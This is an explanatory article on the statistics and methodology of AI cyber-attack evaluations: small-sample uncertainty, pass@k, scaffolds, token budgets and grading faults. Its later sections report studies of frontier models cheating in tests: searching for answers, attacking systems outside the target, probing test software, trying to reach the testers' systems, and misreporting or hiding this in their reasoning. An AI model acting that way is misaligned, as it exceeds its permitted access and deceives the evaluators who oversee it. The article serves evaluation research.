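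[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10 for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the first result and from 31% to 83% for the second. These intervals overlap heavily, so the two results don't show that ability doubled.

Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two results differ, so a direct test such as Fisher's exact test is better. It calculates how often a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur if the 20 attempts, nine of them successful, were divided at random into two groups of ten. That would happen about 37% of the time. The true rates may well differ, and the best guess is still that the second is higher, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Even a model that succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts would not be clearly better than one that succeeded in 3 (p is about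 0.07). It would need 9 successes to meet the usual threshold of p below 0.05.

Ten attempts give almost no support for finer rankings. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the most capable closed models had completed one range six and seven times out of ten. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1 for these counts, the weakest evidence of a difference it can give.

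Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt, since a run that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at once. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 17 steps on the same range, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. But a model stuck at one step usually can't try the later ones, so ten attempts at a 32-step attack count as ten observations, not 320. The steps also vary in difficulty, so six extra steps early in the attack may require less skill than two near the end.

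Zero successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, the one-sided 95% limit. For larger counts, 3 divided by the number of attempts approximates this limit well, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. Few testers could run that many attempts on a range where each one takes all day. A claim that a model "cannot" complete an attack usually rests on far fewer attempts, and means only that the model does not succeed often.

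A few attempts are sometimes enough to show a real difference between models. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and according to Help Net Security the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the p-value would be about 0.01, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But 12 out of 12 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 11 times out of 11.

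All these intervals describe repeated attempts at the same network, so they leave out the variance between tasks, which nobody can estimate from one range. There are few ranges because each is large. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones alone. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the best open models about four to five months behind closed ones on 70 narrow tasks and about seven months behind on its ranges. AISI treated the second figure as weaker evidence because it came from fewer scenarios.

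### At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises quickly with k even when success is rare. If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and 99% in 100. A tester who makes ten attempts, as is typical, would see no successes about 60% of the time. The tester could honestly report that result even though an attacker using the same model would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

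To estimate pass@k from a test with n attempts and c successes, the standard formula is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k of 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts and 21 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed 30% straight into 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. The formula works only for k up to n. Predicting 100 tries from ten attempts means assuming a success rate that the ten attempts pin down very loosely.

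For a benchmark, the chance of success within several tries has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. In the 40-task example, the model succeeds on half of all attempts. Applying 1 − 0.5⁵ to that average gives 97% of tasks solved within five tries, but the true figure is 70%, because five tries are often not enough for the hard half. In an extreme case, a model could average 5% by always solving one task in 20 and never solving the others, and 100 tries would then be no better than one.

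Estimating the average success rate from pass@k is just as uncertain. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese open model, completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. If Irregular had made ten attempts at each scenario, the average success rate could be anywhere from 2% (one success in each of the three) to 23% (ten successes in each).

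The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A Security, an Israeli company, planted 14 flaws in each of its test applications and ran every model three times inside its own hacking software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over the three runs. DeepSeek therefore leads on a single scan, while GLM-5.3 leads when the three runs are combined. Each lead amounts to one flaw out of 14, so neither is a safe basis for choosing a model.

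Pass@k is the right figure when an attacker has a private copy of the target, such as downloadable software, because they can retry unnoticed. It overstates the model's chances on a live network, where an early failure may lock an account or alert the security team, so that later attempts are less likely to succeed or never happen.

Pass@k also overstates what an attacker would get from the model when it is hard to tell which attempt succeeded. A benchmark's grader identifies the real successes, but outside the benchmark somebody has to check each claim, and a model that reports flaws may be wrong most of the time. Suppose each attempt costs $3 and the model claims to find a flaw in 30% of attempts but finds a real one in only 5%. If an expert charges $100 to check each claim, a hundred attempts cost $300 and checking the 30 claims costs $3,000. The five real flaws therefore cost $660 each,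 of which $600 is for checking. If a program can test the claims, for example by running the exploit on a copy of the target, checking costs almost nothing and pass@k is close to what the attacker gets. A tester who reports pass@k should therefore also report how often the model falsely claimed success.

### An average over two scenarios

In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a comparison that depended heavily on small numbers. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency relaying a WIRED report, Vals built two simulated company networks. In the easier scenario, the models had to break into a network through a public website. In the harder one, they had to compromise one company to reach another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed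 73%.

The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes both percentages as averages over the two scenarios. Mediafax gives the counts for the harder one, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). If the averages weight both scenarios equally, the OpenAI model must have completed about 75% of the easier one and DeepSeek about 78%. This fits Mediafax's remark that DeepSeek was slightly ahead in places. The OpenAI model's 8-point lead would then be the average of a 19-point lead on the harder scenario and a 3-point deficit on the easier one.

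Two scenarios that disagree this much can't support a general ranking. The standard error of the 8-point gap, calculated from only the two differences, is about 11 points, and that estimate is very rough. A third network could plausibly have widened the lead or removed it. The harder scenario alone isn't decisive either. Fisher's test on 27 and 21 out of 31 gives a p-value of about 0.13, and it assumes the objectives are independent, although failing one step in an attack often blocks the next.

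The result does support a more modest claim, that a freely downloadable model could complete most of the objectives on both networks. That matters to defenders whichever model is ahead. A Vals researcher also concluded that open models were beginning to catch up with the best closed ones. That may be true, but one comparison on two networks is weak evidence of a trend.

Pass@k matters here too because of the prices. One attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could buy about six to 23 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one OpenAI attempt. The extra attempts would probably make up the difference if DeepSeek sometimes completes the ten objectives it missed in the harder scenario, but they would be wasted if it never does. Only repeated runs on the same network could show which is true.

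## Check the scaffold and the budget

Repeating attempts averages out luck, but it can't correct for a setup that holds the model back every time. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the original Cybench agent, which kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges in memory and stopped after 15 steps. Under that limit, a model will fail a puzzle that needs 20 steps no matter how many times it tries. The margin of error doesn't reflect this problem, because attempts that always fail don't vary, and more attempts only make the wrong score look more precise.

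The scaffold's tools determine what the model can try. Without a debugger, it has to guess how a program behaves instead of watching it run. The scaffold also determines what the model remembers, because a long attack produces far more text than fits in the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. Some scaffolds delete the oldest text, which may include a password the model found an hour earlier. Others use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

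Models also give up or report success too early. A scaffold can end the attempt there or prompt the model to continue, as one of ExploitBench's runners did. Every attempt needs a stopping rule, such as a limit on steps, tokens, time, money or the number of answers. A tester can change any of these settings and get a different score from the same model.

### Meta's low scores and Google's retest

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers who do too little of it publish scores that are too low, as happened early in cyber testing. In *CyberSecEval 2*, a test suite from Meta, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) had models attack small, randomly generated programs. The model had to read a whole program and reply at once with the input that would break it, with no tools and no room to reason in writing. Most models failed to solve the tasks completely,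 and the team concluded that models needed more research before they could write exploits on their own.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated two of the tests with their own scaffold, Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's prompt up to 20 times on each task, so the scaffold's effect can be separated from that of repetition. The table gives the average scores, out of a maximum of 1, of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model must exploit a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory.

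| Setup | Best of 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One attempt with Naptime scored far higher than 20 with Meta's original prompt. All the successes with Meta's prompt were partial solutions that earned half credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they made. In Naptime, the score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

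The retest's other well-known result, a rise from 24% to 76% on memory corruption tasks, is weaker evidence. The 24% was the top score in Meta's paper, while the 76% was GPT-4 Turbo's best of 20 attempts, with a more sensitive crash detector. Some of the tasks also had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. With that solution removed and the same detector in both setups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in Naptime and 0.26 with Meta's prompt on a single attempt, and 0.55 and 0.32 over 20 attempts. So the scaffold helped on these tasks too, though only slightly on a single attempt.

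Meta's scores were far below what the models could do on these puzzles. Its broader conclusion may still have been right at the time, since Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work.

### Palisade's open competitions

A single team can't easily tell how much of a model's ability it has missed. Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, tried to get around this by inviting outsiders to compete (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). In March 2025 it held a contest with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, offering $7,500 in prizes for 20 puzzles over 48 hours.

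Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the puzzles. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of the four was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, which Palisade had entered with little more than a suitable prompt. Another entrant with 19 had spent 17 hours on its agent, and the makers of the top-ranked agent, CAI, had spent about 500. Because the top agents had only one puzzle left to solve, the contest couldn't show whether the extra hours had improved them.

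In a larger contest a week later, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code only 5. Palisade explained that its scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That left roughly 21 challenges within reach, so the missing access explains much, but not all, of the low score. Anyone who saw only this second result would have badly underestimated a system that had matched CAI's puzzle count a week earlier.

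Neither contest held the model constant, so both compared whole systems rather than scaffolds alone. The same problem affects another of Petrov and Volkov's examples, in which Palisade's researchers raised the best score on Intercode from 40% to 92% in five weeks. Petrov and Volkov attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but they cite a 2023 paper for the 40%, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. A better model may account for part of the gain.

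Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that their agent, CAI, later captured 41 of 45 flags at one contest and won $50,000. They argue that puzzle contests are now effectively solved for a well-engineered agent. That is a developer's claim about its own product, but it fits with how quickly agents ran out of challenges in Palisade's first set.

### Larger token budgets

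In 2024 a larger budget often made little difference, because models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake. That changed with models released from about November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks with unusually high limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and both used compaction or a similar method. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

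Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The line must flatten eventually, since no model can score above 100%.

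Single attempts were still cheap. AISI's averaged around $10 at the 50-million limit and never reached $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. Repetition makes testing expensive. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Time horizons also depend on the token budget. When Lyptus, a research group, allowed more tokens, one model's estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

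The effect also appears on long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no skill to do this, only money. But better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would bring the average to between 15 and 16.

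In June 2026 AISI researchers published a broader study. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit. If y is the success rate at a given budget, the measure of improvement was

g = [y(limit) − y(half the limit)] / log₁₀ 2

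which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. The team counted a model as still improving if g was at least 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is 0.301, this requires a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes would be enough. "Still improving" may therefore mean very little for any one model, but the fact that all ten met the test suggests that 50 million tokens was not the ceiling.

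A flat curve is also ambiguous. Two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

In the joint exercise by government institutes, Seah and colleagues found that their two models gained little beyond 1 million tokens on Cybench and Intercode, which seems to contradict this. Model type and task difficulty probably explain most of the difference. Both models were weak, solving about a tenth of Cybench, so extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already failed. Intercode's puzzles are easier, and a model that can solve them usually does so quickly. The models' age alone doesn't explain the result, since the ten models still improving in the AISI study included OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. AISI's scaffold, with its compaction and prompts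 to continue, may also have helped. Nobody has run the joint exercise's models under AISI's conditions, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

A tester with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on command-line work, software engineering and mathematics. Splitting the budget ten ways added only three to six points on average, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Some of the newest models did worse with the split. The later steps of a long attack build on earlier ones, so ten short attempts are probably a poor substitute for one long one, although the team did not test this on cyber tasks.

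### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will never succeed.

To find the lowest point, a tester can run every attempt with a generous limit, record how many tokens each success used, and calculate what each lower limit would have cost. In the invented example below, a model makes 100 attempts, and tokens cost $0.20 per million. For simplicity, each success uses all the tokens allowed by the lowest limit at which it appears.

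| Token limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $40 | $40.00 |
| 5 million | 10 | $99 | $9.94 |
| 10 million | 25 | $189 | $7.58 |
| 20 million | 32 | $339 | $10.61 |
| 50 million | 36 | $747 | $20.76 |

The average cost per success is lowest at a limit of 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 5 million to 10 million adds 15 successes at $6 each, which lowers the average. The next increase adds seven at more than $21 each.

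A tester who stopped at this lowest point, 10 million tokens, would report a success rate of 25% for a model that can reach 36%. AISI is therefore too generous when it suggests that stopping there lets a tester find the most ability without overspending. An attacker who wants cheap successes would probably spend that much, but a well-funded attacker after one valuable target might be willing to pay for the later successes. A report on the danger from a model should also give the success rate at the highest limit.

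Calculating afterwards how an agent would have done under a lower limit also gives only an approximation. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a comparison of penetration-testing agents, points out that a run may unfold differently when the lower limit is actually in place.

Some testers set the limit in money. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers the whole process from finding a flaw to repairing it, ends each attempt after 90 minutes or $10, whichever comes first. An expensive model gets fewer tokens for $10 than a cheap one, so the test compares what models can do for the same money rather than with the same number of tokens.

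### The same model in different scaffolds

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of scaffolds in cybersecurity. Its tasks measure one skill needed to find flaws. The model reads a real program's source code and must produce an input that makes the program take a particular path. The table gives pass rates on 60 tasks for models that the team ran in more than one scaffold. Terminus 2 is a generic scaffold that belongs to none of the models' makers.

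| Model | Claude Code | Tool from the model's maker | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | not tested | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | not tested | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | not tested | 1.7% |

Every model did best in Claude Code, although Anthropic made none of them. The ranking also changes with the scaffold, as GLM-5.2 is ahead of DeepSeek in Claude Code but behind it in Terminus 2. Each model made only one attempt per task, and some attempts produced no valid score, so luck could explain either lead. Luck can't plausibly explain Kimi-K2.6's drop from 35% to 4%. Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls in Terminus 2, against 68 in its maker's own tool, so it wasn't simply doing less in Terminus 2.

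Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a single tool. With a checker that reported how close an input had come to the target, seven models in Claude Code averaged 36.4%, compared with 19.3% without it. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, may also matter. GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% at low effort and 38.3% at high effort, but the difference is only eight tasks out of 60 and could be luck.

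Other comparisons found much smaller differences. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a known flaw affects a particular project. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in OpenAI's Codex than in OpenCode, another coding agent, but used more than twice as many tokens per case. The task requires a judgement rather than a long search, which may be why the scaffold mattered less.

Results on coding tests vary just as widely. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the same model in different coding agents and found that pass rates differed by no more than eight points, although tokens per solved task varied by up to 40 times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 to 48 points on another coding test between a specialised coding scaffold and a general-purpose one. Vats and Golev compared only agents built for coding.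 A scaffold that doesn't suit the task therefore seems to lower scores by far more than the difference between two suitable ones.

The problem may persist with better models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026), an independent researcher who registered his predictions in advance, expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold when answering research questions. His results contradicted this. The largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model he tested. The gap's exact size is uncertain because it falls to 14 points if attempts lost to a software fault count as failures, and because one scaffold had different web tools from the others.

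Because the effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly 50 points, nobody can correct a published score by a standard amount for its scaffold.

### A fixed scaffold or the best one

A tester comparing a new model with the last one needs to use the same scaffold for both. If the scaffold improves as well, the score can't show which change caused the gain. Product claims often have this weakness. *Baselines Before Architecture* reports that GPT-5.5 in plain Codex beat the 91% that PentestGPT V2, a purpose-built hacking scaffold, had achieved with the older Opus 4.5. Someone selling a special scaffold that runs on GPT-5.5 could easily credit the scaffold with a gain that came from the model.

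A simple scaffold is also easier for others to copy, and it no longer seems to reduce performance much. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey and test of automated penetration-testing systems, found that general coding agents with simple prompts were competitive and that adding more tools did not improve results. *Cochise* (2026), which offers a reference scaffold for such research, describes a shift towards simpler designs as models improved.

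But a fixed scaffold can still affect models differently. Terminus 2 was the same for every model, yet it reduced some models' scores almost to zero. A fixed scaffold may also suit one company's models better. At the harder level, Starace's multi-agent scaffold helped Anthropic's models but not Google's or OpenAI's. A small fixed budget can also hide progress, because newer models use extra tokens to solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, across a wide range of budget sizes.

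An attacker has no reason to use the tester's default settings. A tester who wants to estimate what someone could do with a model now should use the best scaffold and the largest budget that an attacker could realistically obtain. This takes more work, and it has no clear stopping point because somebody may later find a better prompt. Even the best score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Two teams that each did their best may also get different scores because one had more time or skill.

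The best available scaffold matters more for deciding whether to release a model, since a weak one could make a dangerous model look safe. A fixed scaffold is better for measuring a trend. Evaluators can serve both purposes by running both. ExploitBench did this in part by testing every model in a plain runner and GPT-5.5 in Codex as well.

### Settings to look for

Missing settings weaken a claim that a model can't do something more than a claim that it can. A verified success stands even if the token limit is unknown, but a model that failed might have succeeded with a larger limit. The main exception is help from the grader, which can make a high score misleading.

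| Setting | What the tester should report | What a gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name, version and any changes | A difference from another team's score may have nothing to do with the model |
| Tools and access | Every tool, and whether the model could reach all the machines it needed | Some tasks may have been impossible |
| Memory | The size of the context window and what happens when it fills up | Failures on long tasks may be due to lost information |
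| Budget | Tokens per attempt, and limits on steps, time and money | A failure shows only that the model did not succeed within an unknown limit |
| Reasoning effort | The level for each model | One model may have had more time to think |
| Prompts to continue | When the scaffold sends them and what they tell the model | The model may have stopped early |
| Answers and feedback | How many answers the model could submit and whether it learned which were wrong | The success may depend on help that an attacker wouldn't have |
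| How attempts ended | How many succeeded, gave up or hit a limit | Readers can't tell whether a larger budget would have helped |

Token limits are comparable only if they count the same tokens. A scaffold usually resends the model its earlier work at every step, so a limit on all tokens runs out much sooner than an equal limit on the tokens the model writes. Limits on steps are even harder to compare. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns on one software engineering test came to about 16 million tokens.

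When a score is low, it is especially useful to know how the attempts ended. In the same study, when the models could learn whether an answer was correct, about 39% of the failed attempts on a command-line test had run out of tokens, compared with only about 1% on the software engineering test. A larger budget might have turned many of the command-line failures into successes, but it would have made little difference on the software engineering test. A curve of success against tokens, which AISI now publishes for The Last Ones, is even more useful. If the curve is still rising where it ends, the final score is a lower bound. A low score should also be treated as a lower bound if the tester gives neither a curve nor a count of attempts that hit the limit.

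## Check that a success was a real success and a failure a real failure

Even with a suitable scaffold and a large budget, a test can miscount successes and failures. On a capture-the-flag task, the grader checks only whether the model submitted the right string. The model can get that string without breaking into the target, by finding it on a website or in a file that the tester forgot to delete.

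*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. A model should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill the tester wants to measure. The grader should award a pass if and only if the model has completed the task. The table lists common faults that break these conditions.

| Fault | What the transcript shows | Effect on the score |
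|---|---|---|
| Answer found online | Searches for the task's name or wording, then a sudden correct answer | Too high |
| Answer remembered from training data (contamination) | A correct answer after little investigation, or details the model never looked up | Too high |
| Unintended shortcut | Work on a system other than the target, or a solution that skips the difficult part | Too high |
| Task that nobody can solve | Every model gets stuck at the same point, often with the same error message | Too low |
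| Grader that accepts wrong work | A pass with no sign that the attack took effect | Too high |
| Grader that rejects right work | A working attack followed by a fail | Too low |

Contamination is the hardest of these to detect, because a model can have memorized a solution and still go through the steps of an investigation. A tester can set a new flag for every attempt, and a model that submits the published flag must have memorized it. But this doesn't catch a model that has memorized only the method. Comparing the model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ended is a better check, though the newer tasks may be harder. Either contamination or harder tasks could explain GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on newer flaws.

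Grading errors don't affect all models equally. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of failed attempts that the grader wrongly accepts, and r the share of successful attempts that it wrongly rejects. The reported score is then

t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. A model with a true success rate of 5% then scores about 14%, nearly three times its true rate, while a model with a true rate of 90% scores about 87%. Wrongly accepted failures inflate weak models' scores most, because weak models fail more often.

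### An audit of CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents, including Cybench. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Most of the ten don't test hacking, but the same faults could occur in any test. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, and the grader checked only that the agent had left the records unchanged.

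The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench while it was still in development. This benchmark tests whether models can exploit real flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a database's log but didn't check that the database had executed it, so a model could pass without a working attack. According to Zhu and colleagues, this grading error raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

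CVE-Bench also had a shortcut. In one kind of task, the model had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so models could pass by contacting it directly, without attacking the application. The team became suspicious because models passed this kind of task consistently in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked the direct route.

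The only reliable way to correct an older CVE-Bench score is to regrade the saved attempts or rerun them. Subtracting these amounts wouldn't work, because a model that carried out real attacks would have gained less from the faults than one that didn't.

Faults can also lower scores by a similar amount. In the browser section of OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. But the broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have solved all of them. The estimate is better read as an upper limit on the effect of the faults.

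### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

Models sometimes look for shortcuts themselves, including ones that the rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) analysed this behaviour in models that nobody had prompted to cheat. AISI defined cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes to reach the goal by an unintended route. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

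AISI used another language model as a monitor to read each transcript, including the tested model's written reasoning, and label any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many cases it missed.

All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

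| Model | Developer | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is about three points either way, or more if many of the 475 attempts were at the same tasks. If the other models had a similar number of attempts, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

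AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases, but they are lower bounds only if it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. The estimate of how many it missed may also be too low, because it is based on cheating that people had spotted, which is probably more obvious than the cheating they hadn't.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't measure how far cheating inflated the scores. If all 67 of GPT-5.4's detected attempts had worked, and the model would otherwise have failed each time, its score would have been 14 points too high. The actual effect on AISI's published scores is probably much smaller, because staff read transcripts before publication and AISI says that, as far as it knows, none of its reported successes came from cheating.

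Models commonly cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems, setting off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against weaker security. An impossible task normally lowers a score, but it can raise one if a model cheats successfully and nobody notices.

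Asking the model afterwards what it did is a poor check, because the models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a tester should state the rules precisely before calling a surprising action cheating.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to whether it cheated. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of the cases where it cheated. A reader therefore has to examine the commands the model ran as well as its reasoning.

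### One model, three time horizons

Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this decision in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The tasks involved software rather than hacking, but cyber testers face the same decision. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

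| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. An ordinary pass rate would have moved much less. If a model made 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 20 attempts at cheating, its score would be 40% if cheating counted as failure, 50% if it were excluded and 60% if it counted as success. A time horizon is more sensitive because it is the task length at which a model's success curve crosses 50%, which for a strong model depends on a few very long tasks. Dropping Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of those tasks, which is why the middle interval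 extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule also determines how Sol ranks against other models. A score of 11.3 hours places it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It would apparently be far ahead of both if its score were over 270 hours.

Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated makes a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it may have found the shortcut first. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model did not do. METR's usual rule, counting them as failures, is the most sensible default for showing that a model has an ability, because it credits only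 honest successes. But it can make a model look too weak, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to release it. As with refusals, publishing all three counts lets readers apply any of the rules.

Cheating in a cyber test may also be evidence of the ability being tested. A model that breaks into the test software has shown some hacking ability, even though it hasn't solved the task. Evaluators should describe such attempts separately and not count them towards the score.

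METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This makes the conclusion less independent than if METR had relied on its own measurements. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

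### Zero Energy's faulty router

The successes in AISI's Zero Energy test were real, but the test was easier than AISI had intended. AISI, which published the results on 1 December 2026, built the test network with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security, the network had separate sections for corporate work, management and research, and its defences included a dedicated machine for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

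Two of the faults discussed above are unlikely here. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up online, and the network was new, so its solution was unlikely to be in their training data.

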